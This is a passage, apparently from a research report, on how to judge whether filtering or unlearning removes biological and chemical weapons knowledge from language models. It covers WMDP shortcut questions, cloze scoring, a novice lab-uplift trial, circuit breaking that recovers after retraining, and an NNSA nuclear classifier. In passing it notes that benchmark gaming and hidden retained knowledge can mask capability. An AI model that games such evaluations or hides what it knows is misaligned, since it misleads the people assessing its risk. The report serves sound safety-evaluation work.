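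The main measure was success at the three middle tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), so access to a model made no detectable difference. The strongest sign of a benefit on a single task was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. That difference was just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (P = 0.059). It met the standard among people who attended at least 35 sessions, but that comparison is less reliable because people chose whether to keep attending.

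The trial had only nine successes, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly a quarter of the internet group's success rate to more than two and a half times that rate.

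The team then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that it chose after seeing the data. The pooled results suggested that using a language model makes a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also got further within tasks. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with language models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

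Written tests from about the same time point to a much larger benefit. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners eight sets of biology problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test and the one on human pathogens. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The study had only 57 participants, ten of whom worked on the written questions, but even the bottom of its range, 2.63, is above the top of the laboratory trial's range.

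Dividing 4.16 by 1.4 would not meaningfully measure the gap, because accuracy on questions and success at lab work are different measures. But differences between the models cannot explain the gap, because the two studies used mostly the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

The users are probably part of the explanation. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the benchmark questions in precise technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored beginners who were using them. In the laboratory, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching.

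The models seemed to help most with growing cells, which takes clean handling and a trained eye, skills that people cannot write down. The researchers expected beginners to find this task hard, but more than half managed it without a model. Assembling DNA depends more on written information, but models often supplied wrong sequences and materials. People who used them placed their first orders sooner than the internet group and got them right about as often.

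The trial is itself a surrogate experiment, and it was easier than a real attempt would be. The participants never handled a dangerous virus, and they did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. The DNA task was also simpler than real work of its kind. But the participants had only four hours of training with language models, and those models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues say their figures may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case.

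The trial gives people defining a hazard less reason to treat a model's score on a written test as a measure of the danger the model adds. A filter that halved a model's score on a troubleshooting test would not necessarily halve the help a beginner gets from the model, and it might make little difference to someone learning mainly from videos.

### Should technique count as part of the hazard?

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) treats the ability to troubleshoot biological protocols as a sign of risk, because it could make complex work on weapons much easier for untrained people. There is a good case for this, since technique takes years to learn, while a fact about a particular organism may take up one line in a paper. If technique is scarcer, a model that can teach it is worrying whichever organism the test uses. Testers can also work openly with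 thousands of harmless protocols at a time, and other laboratories can check their results.

The case against using harmless organisms as a proxy is that the questions test techniques many thousands of people already know, including students, brewers and hospital technicians. The questions can't test the additional knowledge that would make those techniques dangerous, so two models could score the same on yeast even if only one could supply that knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* makes a similar distinction even for the Virology Capabilities Test, which it treats as a measure of relevant knowledge and not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

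The trial partly supports both sides. Models helped people get started and progress through the early steps, which mostly takes technique and planning. The models were least reliable where the work required exact, specific information.

The two positions are easier to reconcile when the purpose of the test is clear. A developer deciding whether a finished model needs closer examination can sensibly begin with harmless protocols, since a model that fails them is unlikely to be able to help with anything harder. A developer defining what a filter should remove needs to separate dangerous documents from ordinary ones, and knowledge of technique doesn't separate them because it appears in both. For a filter, questions about yeast therefore test knowledge that should be kept. If a filtered model does worse on them than an unfiltered one, the filter has removed ordinary biology.

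### Excluding a whole branch of biology

Developers of genome models have tried a cruder solution. These models learn from genetic sequences instead of text, predicting the next letter of DNA much as a language model predicts the next word. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, trained it on the genomes of bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms but deliberately left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals, plants and fungi). *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) confirms that the training data still included viruses that infect bacteria.

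A computer can apply this definition without an expert, a classifier or a threshold, because databases usually record what a virus infects. The definition also avoids the attention hazard that a list of the most worrying viruses would create, because it covers every virus of every animal, plant and fungus without singling any out.

The rule also depends on knowledge not carrying over from one group of viruses to the other. Bacteriophages are common stand-ins for human viruses in disinfection studies because the two are alike in some respects, and a model might learn something general about viruses from them. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examines how well the exclusion holds. It tests whether training Evo 2 further on some of the excluded viruses improves the model's performance on others. It also tests whether the model's internal activity,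 before and after that training, can be used to predict the effects of mutations and the severity of the disease a virus causes. Successful predictions before the extra training would mean that the model had learned some of the excluded knowledge from the permitted data.

A category based on the host makes both errors from the lager example. It misses dangerous bacteria, because they are not viruses. It also covers viruses that harm only crops or insects, the carrier virus that Active Site's novices tried to make, and even the viruses of baker's yeast.

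## What does a low score on a proxy test show?

Researchers usually judge a filter by testing the model trained on the filtered text. On the full set of WMDP biology questions, O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 52.79%, while the model trained with their strong filter, which uses only the blocklist, scored 39.91%. Missing knowledge probably explains part of the drop, but other factors can also lower a multiple-choice score or keep it high.

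| Possible cause | Effect on the score | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model lost cues that helped it guess | Lowers it | Remove questions that contain such cues |
| The model is not used to the question format | Lowers it | Give every model practice in the format |
| Filtering damaged its biology in general | Lowers it | Test harmless biology |
| The model refuses to answer | Lowers it | Count the refusals |
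| The model has the knowledge but does not show it | Lowers it | Train it a little more on unrelated text |
| The wording of the options gives the answer away | Keeps it high | Show the options without the question |
| The training data included the test questions | Keeps it high | Use questions that nobody has published |
| The model works out the answer from harmless facts | Keeps it high | Ask for facts that nobody could work out |

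Suppose the recipe publisher asks a model what marzipan is made of and offers four answers: "walnuts", "pecans", "hazelnuts" and "sweet almonds, finely ground and mixed with sugar". Someone who had never heard of marzipan would probably pick the last answer because it is the only detailed one.

### Answers without questions

Many of WMDP's biology questions have this flaw. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Both of their filtered models scored below 46% on the full test.

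They then showed three larger open models only the four answer options, without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B picked the right one 54.67% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have got the top score by seeing the test during training, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024.

All three models got the same 405 questions right, or 31.8% of the total. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 179 (1,273 × 0.547 × 0.514 × 0.501), so they were probably relying on much the same information. The team classed these 405 as shortcut questions, which a model can answer from the options alone, and called the remaining 868 the robust subset.

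| Questions | Unfiltered model | Model with the strong filter | Model with the weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 questions | 52.79% | 39.91% | 41.16% |
| The 405 shortcut questions | 73.33% | 49.14% | 56.79% |
| The 868 robust questions | 43.20% | 34.68% | 33.87% |

The model with the weak filter gave 148 fewer correct answers than the unfiltered one. Nearly half of that drop (67 answers) came from shortcut questions, which larger models could answer without reading them.

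There are two possible explanations for those 67 answers. The unfiltered model may have read enough technical biology to recognise what a correct answer usually looks like, and filtering may have removed that ability. Or the unfiltered model may have known the facts. A question can count as a shortcut question even when it takes knowledge to answer, because sometimes only one option is true. If the options are that almonds grow underground, on vines, in water or on trees, someone who knows about almonds can pick the right one without seeing the question. So the audit probably removed some fair questions along with the flawed ones.

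It also left some cues in. Subtracting the 405 shared answers from Llama 3.3's total leaves about 291 correct answers on the 868 robust questions, or 33.5%, even though the model wasn't shown the questions. The same subtraction gives 28.7% for Llama 4 Scout and 26.8% for OLMo 2. The filtered models were shown the questions and scored around 34%, so their scores are not much evidence of any knowledge of the answers. However, Llama 3.3 is about ten times their size and may be better at using cues.

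### Scoring each answer separately

The team's second method, a cloze test, prevents the model from comparing the options. A computer gives the model the question four times, each time followed by a different answer, and calculates how probable that answer is as a continuation according to the model. A long answer is less probable than a short one simply because it contains more words, so the calculation corrects for length:

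score of an answer = log P(answer | question) / length of the answer.

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. For the marzipan question, the almond answer would no longer stand out as the longest. To answer correctly, the model would have to assign a higher probability to almonds than to walnuts after the word "marzipan".

Some questions don't work in this form, such as those with the option "all of the above". The team used o3, an OpenAI model, to identify 197 such questions, and removing them left 1,076.

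| Model | Robust multiple-choice questions | Cloze questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% |

(The robust scores differ slightly from those in the previous table because O'Brien and colleagues report two sets of figures.)

On the robust multiple-choice questions, the unfiltered model scored 18.0 points above chance and the strongly filtered model scored 10.4 points above, so filtering left about 58% of the above-chance performance. On the cloze questions it left none, but with 1,076 questions the score has a margin of error of about ±2.6 points, so up to about 18% of the original advantage could remain undetected. The team's blog post describes the result as "near-random chance", which is accurate for the cloze test but not for the multiple-choice test.

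### Two formats, two conclusions

Multiple-choice questions test recognition, so a model may pick the right option through a vague association between two terms or by ruling out the other three. A score clearly above chance shows that the model still has something that helps it answer, but this could be a trace of the knowledge or an ability to read cues in the questions.

A cloze test is more demanding than a multiple-choice test because the model has to favour the right answer without seeing the alternatives. A model that has learned the fact can still fail, for instance because it would have phrased the answer differently. All the open models that O'Brien and colleagues tested for comparison scored much lower on cloze questions. Llama 3.1 8B got 72.43% of all the multiple-choice questions right but only 46.28% of the cloze questions. Gemma-3 4B scored 61.04% on the full multiple-choice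 test, about eight points more than the team's unfiltered model, but their cloze scores were almost the same, at 36.15% and 36.34%.

The cloze result is therefore good evidence that the filtered model rarely favours the tested facts on its own, but weaker evidence that those facts are gone. The multiple-choice score makes filtering look less effective, but it matters more for a safety claim because a user who has narrowed a problem to four possibilities can list them and ask the model to choose.

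The test format can change which safeguard looks better. The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it processes hazardous text. Circuit breaking produced slightly lower multiple-choice scores, and filtering produced slightly lower cloze scores.

The difference became clearer when the team trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The circuit-broken model's score on the proxy questions soon rose again, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Articles unrelated to virology could hardly have taught the model specialist virology, so it must have kept much of that knowledge. Two models can therefore have equally low scores even though only one lacks the knowledge.

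### Practice, damage and false facts

A filter that removes biology documents also removes biology exams, so a filtered model may have had less practice with multiple-choice questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered model extra training on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training set, after screening them with their blocklist.

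If lack of practice had caused the gap, the filtered model should have gained more than the unfiltered one. On the robust questions, the unfiltered model rose from 43.55% to 45.62% and the filtered one from 33.87% to 35.83%, so the gap went from 9.7 points to 9.8. This is fairly convincing evidence that lack of practice was not the cause. The team suggests the gap didn't narrow because both models had already seen 28.6 million documents from Flan, a collection of practice tasks that includes many multiple-choice questions. The team did not repeat the check with the strong filter or the cloze questions.

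Neither filter made the model much worse overall. MMLU accuracy fell from 44.92% to 43.21% with the strong filter and to 44.82% with the weak one. But without a separate test of harmless virology, a low WMDP score can't show whether the model lost the whole subject or only the dangerous part, because either loss would lower the score.

Scores can also rise without any gain in true knowledge. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget corpus in two ways. One version replaced names, numbers and technical terms with plausible but wrong ones. The other replaced the information with garbled school-level cell biology. The team mixed these documents into the later stage of training, expecting the model to learn false facts and score even lower, but its scores often went up.

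The team suspects that text resembling biology made the model more sensitive to the cues in the questions. Alternatively, some true statements may have survived the rewriting, since the instructions for the first version were to leave common knowledge alone. A separate experiment fits the team's explanation. The researchers altered the filtered models' internal activity, using a change tuned to produce correct answers on 32 other questions. This raised multiple-choice scores surprisingly well but did not work on the cloze test. Real biological knowledge should have helped with both, so the alteration probably brought out a general skill at multiple-choice questions.

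### The same papers on both sides

Even a test without any cues would have another problem, because O'Brien and colleagues built their filter's blocklist and classifier from the forget corpus, which includes the papers the questions come from.

It is as if the recipe publisher wrote a quiz from ten cookbooks, built a filter that recognised their vocabulary, and found that the filtered model failed the quiz. The publisher would know that the filter works on those ten cookbooks, but little about whether it works on others.

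The experiment still shows that removing documents with a known vocabulary can remove the facts that go with it, even from a collection of 400 million documents. If the same facts had been scattered across thousands of web pages that the filter missed, the scores would hardly have changed.

The team wrote a second test, but it has the same weakness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers in the forget corpus, and was told not to make the right answer the longest. That should have reduced the cues, but the questions still came from the papers that had defined the filter. The filtered models scored close to chance when they had to answer from memory, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt. A low score from memory therefore doesn't show what a model could do when given the right document.

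### What an independent test would need

The easiest way to avoid this circularity would be to build the filter from half of the papers and test the model only on questions written from the other half. Li and colleagues have not published which question came from which paper, so only they could do this at present. The test would also be weak, because both halves would reflect the same specialists' idea of what matters.

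A stronger test would use questions written by other experts, working from a description of the threat without seeing WMDP's papers or the blocklist. They would keep the questions private until the developer had finished the filter, so that nobody could adjust the filter to fit them. The developer would then give this test, and a second one on harmless biology, to two otherwise identical models, one filtered and one unfiltered. If the filter works beyond its own sources, the filtered model should score lower on the first test and about the same on the second. If it scores lower on both, the filter has removed biology in general. If it scores lower on neither, the good result on WMDP was probably specific to WMDP.

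Some suitable questions may already exist. According to its *2025 in Review*, SecureBio has written several tests that it doesn't publish, including ones on human pathogens, general molecular biology and advanced research problems. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the human-pathogen test has 100 text-only questions, and the molecular biology test has 200 on routine laboratory knowledge. The human-pathogen test could be used to measure the hazard, and the molecular biology test to measure the damage. Guessing rarely works on either test, as on the Virology Capabilities Test.

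Neither would be perfect. SecureBio helped to build WMDP, so its specialists may share some assumptions about what is dangerous. With 100 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so a modest effect would be hard to detect. The questions may also be too hard for models the size of O'Brien and colleagues'. If a small unfiltered model already gets almost everything wrong, filtering can't lower its score, and the test couldn't show whether filtering worked. The developer would have to wait for a larger filtered model, or the test's writers would have to add easier questions.

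### Why the score sets no minimum

Independent questions would still cover only some of what the specifier is worried about. Let c be the share of the target hazard that the test covers, a the share of this covered part that the filter has removed, and b the share of the uncovered part that it has removed. The total share removed is

R = c · a + (1 − c) · b.

A low score is evidence that a is high, but it is not direct evidence about b. Even a perfect result (a = 1) guarantees only that R is at least c.

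Suppose there are 200 nut recipes, and the publisher's test covers the 60 that use almonds or walnuts, so c is 0.3. The filter removes 57 of these 60 (a = 0.95), and the model does no better than chance on the test. The test score would be the same whether the filter caught 90% of the other 140 recipes or only 10%. If it caught 90%, it removed 91.5% of all the nut recipes (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.9). If it caught 10%, because the others use words such as "cashew" and "chestnut" that were not on its list, it removed 35.5%.

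The guarantee is weaker still for weapons knowledge, because the specialists deliberately kept the most dangerous material out of WMDP. The test may therefore cover none of the target hazard directly. If so, c is zero, the formula reduces to R = b, and the score sets no minimum.

We can still infer something about b. A filter that removes every almond recipe will usually remove many cashew recipes too, because they share words like "roasted" and "nutty". Removing a precursor could also make some of the remaining hazardous knowledge unusable. But both arguments depend on how the proxy relates to the hazard, and a lower proxy score doesn't strengthen either. A developer who improves a filter until the WMDP score falls from 27% to 25% has learned a little more about a but nothing about b.

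### WMDP scores in 2026

Developers still use WMDP to assess new models. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has a section on it, and two other reports from 2026 give WMDP scores for a range of open models.

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 73.3% | Same |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 65.9% | Same |
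| Code World Model | 78.1% | 64.6% | Same |
| GLM-5.3 | Not given | 78.2% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Kimi K3 | Not given | 77.0% | Same |
| Beam | Not given | 62.4% | Same |

The best biology scores here are only about four points above the 82% that GPT-4 scored in 2024. The top two models are a tenth of a point apart, and each score has a margin of error of nearly two points. The test can no longer distinguish between strong models, but it can still detect a filter's effect if that effect is large.

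The chemistry scores from the two reports are not strictly comparable. Reflection, the company that developed Beam, compared the probabilities the models gave to the letters A, B, C and D immediately after the word "Answer:", so the models could not write an answer or reason first. Meta's testers, by contrast, recorded refusals: gpt-oss-120b declined 0.6% of the biology questions (about eight) and 1.7% of the chemistry questions (about seven). These refusals were few, but a model that refused more often could get a low score while knowing most of the answers.

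The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes Beam's chemistry score as a measure of knowledge on a forced-choice test, which cannot show whether a model would help someone in conversation or combine what it knows to complete a task with several steps. The report says that high accuracy "does not, by itself, demonstrate operational chemical-weapons capability". Reflection still used the score, together with outside testing, when it rated Beam's chemical risk as limited. The rating is relative to comparable open models and means that Beam adds nothing material to what they already offer.

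In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the published practices of eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg consider WMDP much less informative than the Virology Capabilities Test because many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz. They suggest this may be because its creators designed it for unlearning research, not to measure practical laboratory knowledge.

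Others object to the wider practice. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues against relying on assessments that lack theoretical validity or rigour, and calls for experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) states that a lower WMDP score does not show that a model has lost a hazardous ability completely or permanently. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, adds that existing question sets are often small or narrow.

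In *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, SecureBio accepts that trials with people doing biological tasks would be the strongest evidence, but argues that written question-based tests are still important. That seems right for a developer who has to assess a new model within weeks, since a laboratory trial like Active Site's takes months.

Ho and Berg, much like Li and colleagues, treat a low score as reassuring and a high one as ambiguous. Treating a low score as reassuring is reasonable for an ordinary model, because nobody has tried to lower its score. If it does badly on virology questions, it is probably weak at biology in general, including the dangerous parts that the questions don't cover.

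Filtering breaks that link. O'Brien and colleagues' models scored low because the team had removed text on the test's own topics, and they may have kept related knowledge that an ordinary model with the same score would lack. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns more generally that developers can game a benchmark by optimising a model for the score instead of the underlying ability. The effect on the score is the same even if nobody intends to game it. Beam's 62.4% in chemistry is an ordinary score, since Reflection describes no pretraining filter aimed at chemical weapons. If Reflection filtered the data for a later version using WMDP's topics as the guide, and that version scored 40%, the score would be weaker evidence of ignorance about chemistry outside the test than the same score from an unfiltered model.

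## How can a proxy be checked against content that stays secret?

A developer who has only proxies can test a filter only against other proxies. Someone who already holds hazardous content could test the model or the filter on it and publish only the result. The WMDP paper reports doing this on a small scale with questions withheld from release. A US nuclear agency has done something similar for a different kind of classifier.

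### The 122 withheld questions

Li and colleagues privately tested Zephyr-7B on the 122 biology questions they had withheld. The model's scores on these questions roughly matched its scores on the public ones, both before unlearning (63.7%) and after (31.2%). They concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous biology.

With 122 questions, each private score has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points either way. A fall of roughly 30 points is far too large to be chance, but how much knowledge the model kept is much less certain. If the private score ended at 31%, the true figure for questions of this kind could be as low as 23%, which is no better than guessing. It could be as high as 39%, in which case the model kept more than a third of its above-chance performance.

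Li and colleagues wanted to know whether scores on the two sets rise and fall together. Measuring one model twice can't show this, because a straight line fits any two points. Testing a dozen models would be better, though strong models would probably do well on both sets simply because they are more capable overall.

Both sets of questions also came from the same project and share a format and threat models. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the public questions. If the private questions have this flaw too, part of the agreement before unlearning came from shared cues and is not evidence about hazardous knowledge.

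The 122 questions are also not a fair sample of the target hazard. Their writers were working on a public benchmark and presumably left out anything they already knew to be unpublishable. The private set therefore consists of questions that a writer found acceptable but a reviewer found too sensitive, which puts them near the border between yellow and red.

### Virology fell too

The unlearning procedure also damaged the model's knowledge of harmless subjects close to the hazard, so the private score may have fallen as part of that wider damage. The last column of this table gives the share of above-chance performance that Zephyr-7B kept.

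| Questions | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| College biology | 68.1% | 63.2% | 89% |
| Public WMDP biology | 63.7% | 31.2% | 16% |
| Introductory virology | 52.4% | 25.9% | 3% |
| Withheld WMDP biology | About the same as public | About the same as public | Roughly 16%, with a wide margin |

Scores fell even more on the introductory virology exam than on the questions the procedure targeted. The exam would therefore also count as a proxy for especially hazardous knowledge by the test that Li and colleagues applied to WMDP, because a model that lost introductory virology also lost most of the hazardous knowledge, though nobody would choose that exam to define a weapons hazard.

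Suppose the recipe publisher keeps ten marzipan recipes secret, removes knowledge of almond cakes from its model, and finds that the model can no longer answer questions about the marzipan either. If the model also can no longer explain how to make custard, the publisher has probably removed knowledge of desserts in general. The publisher wanted the marzipan knowledge gone, and it is, but the result is little evidence about whether almond cakes were the right target.

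A more precise filter that spared introductory virology would remove less harmless knowledge, but some of the sensitive knowledge might survive along with it. The result on the private questions therefore applies only to the blunt procedure that was tested, and a developer using a more careful one would have to repeat the check. Ideally, the developer would add a third set of questions that are as hard and specialised as the private ones but harmless. If the private score fell much further than the score on that third set, the proxy would have singled out hazardous knowledge rather than specialised knowledge in general.

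The check is still some evidence that removing yellow knowledge also removes red knowledge. If the private score had stayed near 60%, it would have cast serious doubt on that idea. The check also suggests that the public set still tests at least partly the same thing as the questions the reviewers deleted.

Some evidence suggests that the procedure did more than stop the model from giving its answers. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple program, to predict the right answer from the model's internal activity, and it did only slightly better than guessing. However, they describe this test only for the public questions, and it cannot rule out knowledge stored in a form that a simple program would miss.

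All of this concerns unlearning, not filtering. Anyone can download the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, so whoever holds the 122 questions could test them quickly. But 122 questions are barely enough to detect an effect of the size seen on the full public test, where the strong filter lowered the score by about 13 points. With 122 questions, the difference between two models has a margin of error of about 12 points, or somewhat less because both would answer the same questions.

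### A classifier built with a nuclear agency

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, knows what the hazard is in its field but is not allowed to tell a private company. In 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier it had worked on with the NNSA that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy.

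NNSA staff first spent a year trying to get dangerous help from Claude models in a secure environment. The agency used what they learned to write a list of risk indicators at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's team. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. It then generated hundreds of synthetic prompts, some concerning and some benign, from examples the agency supplied, and ran them through the classifier. The agency checked whether the scores matched the intended labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the cycle.

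Synthetic prompts let the agency protect classified information and Anthropic protect its users' conversations. They also avoid a legal difficulty, because people with access to nuclear secrets are not allowed to confirm which pages in the open literature are accurate, but they can judge an invented prompt without confirming anything about a published page.

In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures together imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were concerning. If h is that share, the only errors are the missed prompts, so

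0.052 · h = 0.038, and h ≈ 0.73.

The false-alarm result therefore depends on the other quarter of the prompts. If there were 300 prompts, about 81 were benign. A classifier could get all 81 right and still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.6%, or 360 false alarms in every 10,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects.

The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of real traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged conversations that were only about those events. A second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. Anthropic found real conversations "more complex and surprising" than its synthetic ones but reports that the classifier still performed well. The classifier also caught deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own testers,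 who did not know it was running. This result is better evidence than the synthetic score because the testers were not writing prompts for this classifier.

### Why the nuclear result does not carry over to a filter

This classifier classifies conversations, not training data, so its 94.8% doesn't measure the recall of a pretraining filter. Conversations usually contain some evidence of what the user wants, which documents lack. A page that explains how a reactor works may be equally useful to a student and to someone who intends harm.

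A question can also be recognisably suspicious without containing any secret. Someone who asks how to make marzipan reveals an interest in it, but not how it is made. A pretraining filter, however, has to recognise the answer. Indicators that could identify answers would have to include more about which technical details matter, so the agency might not be able to share them at the same classification level.

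Mistakes in a pretraining filter also last longer than mistakes in the conversation classifier. A document that the filter misses becomes part of what the model has learned. If the classifier misses one exchange, another safeguard may catch the next, and Anthropic can change the classifier while the model is in use.

Even for conversations, the synthetic score doesn't fully show how well the classifier works. The agency's indicators shaped the classifier and its examples shaped the test, so neither would expose a danger that the agency left out because it was too sensitive to share. Repeated testing and correction can also fit a classifier to the style of the test prompts, unless the last test uses new ones.

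The arrangement still has one clear advantage over Li and colleagues' check, because an outside body that knows the hazard agreed with the labels and the check did not rest on Anthropic's judgment alone. But each verdict reveals a little. A few hundred verdicts on carefully chosen prompts would show fairly well where the agency draws the line, so it can offer this service only to a partner it trusts.

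### Behind the black bars

O'Brien and colleagues give the most open account of a pretraining filter for biology. They print the prompts used for the blocklist and the labels, but replace the kinds of content that count as a biological risk with the word "REDACTED". The headings for harmless terms, such as general biology and words common in ordinary text, are still visible.

They treated the prompt for writing false biology papers the same way. The prompt included an example passage before and after rewriting, and the paper prints the false version but blacks out the true one.

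An outsider can still repeat part of the study. The filtered and unfiltered models are public, so anyone can rerun the tests or write new ones. A well-funded group could also build its own filter from the published code and train its own models. O'Brien and colleagues ran their complete filter in about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, and training a model took much longer.

The second group's criteria would necessarily differ from the hidden ones. If it got a different result, nobody outside the original team could tell whether the first result was fragile or the second group had filtered something else. Outsiders also can't check individual decisions, because the team withheld the removed documents too.

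Someone who cannot see the redacted rule could still observe its effects. The filtered and unfiltered models are otherwise nearly the same, so asking both about hundreds of subjects would show where the filter changed their answers. This would help a researcher who suspects that the filter removed too much immunology. It would also help someone who wants to know what the team considered dangerous, although the results would be imprecise with models this small.

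O'Brien and colleagues published a random sample of 100 terms from their blocklist, which was a good compromise. If 10 of them looked harmless, a reader could tell without seeing the rest that the harmless share of the whole list was probably between 4% and 16%. Readers could estimate the filter's precision in the same way from a random sample of a few hundred removed documents, with the truly sensitive ones counted but not shown.

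### What developers say about their filters

Checking a filter matters more when a company uses it to justify a release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they can safely publish a model's weights, the internal numbers that anyone can then copy and alter. In its own tests on protein models, the institute found filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable when someone trains the model further. To judge such a justification, a reader needs to know what the developer filtered for.

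O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that companies which mentioned filtering weapons hazards out of their training data gave no precise details of the filters or of how they had judged the filters' success.

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the training-data filter for OpenAI's open-weight models in one sentence. OpenAI removed harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content filters it had built for its 2024 model GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), which examines how dangerous an attacker could make the same models, adds that OpenAI downsampled several biology-related datasets by a factor of about two.

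Downsampling usually means taking fewer documents from a dataset without judging each one, so a harmless paper is as likely to be removed as a dangerous one. The choice of datasets then serves as the hazard definition, and OpenAI does not name the datasets in that description.

A developer that reuses a filter also reuses its hazard definition. OpenAI ran GPT-4o on its own computers, where it could add safeguards later. It cannot do that for gpt-oss, and according to the model card, nobody can revoke access to a released model. A definition that was adequate for GPT-4o might be too narrow for a model whose only safeguard is its training data.

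The missing definition matters less because OpenAI also tested the finished model. It trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to behave as an attacker would want, and its safety advisory group concluded that even this version did not reach the company's "High" level for biological and chemical risk. This result is evidence about the model's abilities regardless of what the filter removed, but it doesn't show how much the filter contributed. Measuring that would require an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

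Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, called the companies "incredibly secretive" in an interview with Fortune (2025) and said that publishing the Deep Ignorance work "enables more people to do better".

Later product documents are, if anything, vaguer. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 mentions classifiers that screen out harmful or sensitive content, and gives sexual material involving a minor as an example. It also refers to "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks". OpenAI used the same sentence a year later in its card for an update to GPT-5.6. OpenAI's 2026 summary of training data for GPT-6 Astra lists "safety filtering" beside the removal of duplicates and low-quality text.

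Anthropic (2026) mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification" in its short Transparency Hub summaries of Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. "Classification" could mean a weapons classifier like the one in the company's pretraining experiment, or a program that removes spam.

The European Union's AI Act requires a public summary of training content. The form for this summary has a section on illegal content and an optional section for other information about data processing, but no question specifically about weapons knowledge. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that it removes illegal content by "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" and enters "Not applicable" in the optional section. Most of the biology that a weapons filter targets is legal to publish, so a developer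 can complete the form without mentioning such a filter.

Developers have a fair reason to keep the criteria themselves private, because a precise definition can leak. The same reason does not cover much of what is missing. A company could safely publish:

- the date of the hazard definition and the kinds of expert who wrote it
- the share of documents that the filter removed, by broad type of source
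- the filter's precision on a random sample, with the number of documents that people read
- test scores for two otherwise identical models, one filtered and one unfiltered

O'Brien and colleagues published the second and fourth of these for their research models, and neither seems likely to help an attacker. The precision figure has a limit, because checking flagged documents, as Anthropic staff did for their experimental filter, cannot show what the filter missed.

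### Ways to let someone look

A developer could publish all four items and still be using a poor definition, so an outsider has to compare the definition with the hazard. Several arrangements are possible, and they differ in what the outsider examines.

| Arrangement | Main cost | Remaining blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted body tests the model on private questions | Writing and guarding the questions | Dangers the writers did not think of |
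| A trusted body runs the filter over secret documents | Guarding the documents | Web pages unlike those documents |
| Cleared reviewers read the criteria and samples | Scarce specialists | Missed documents with very low scores |
| The developer pairs a public proxy with private criteria | Keeping the two in step | Any gap between them |

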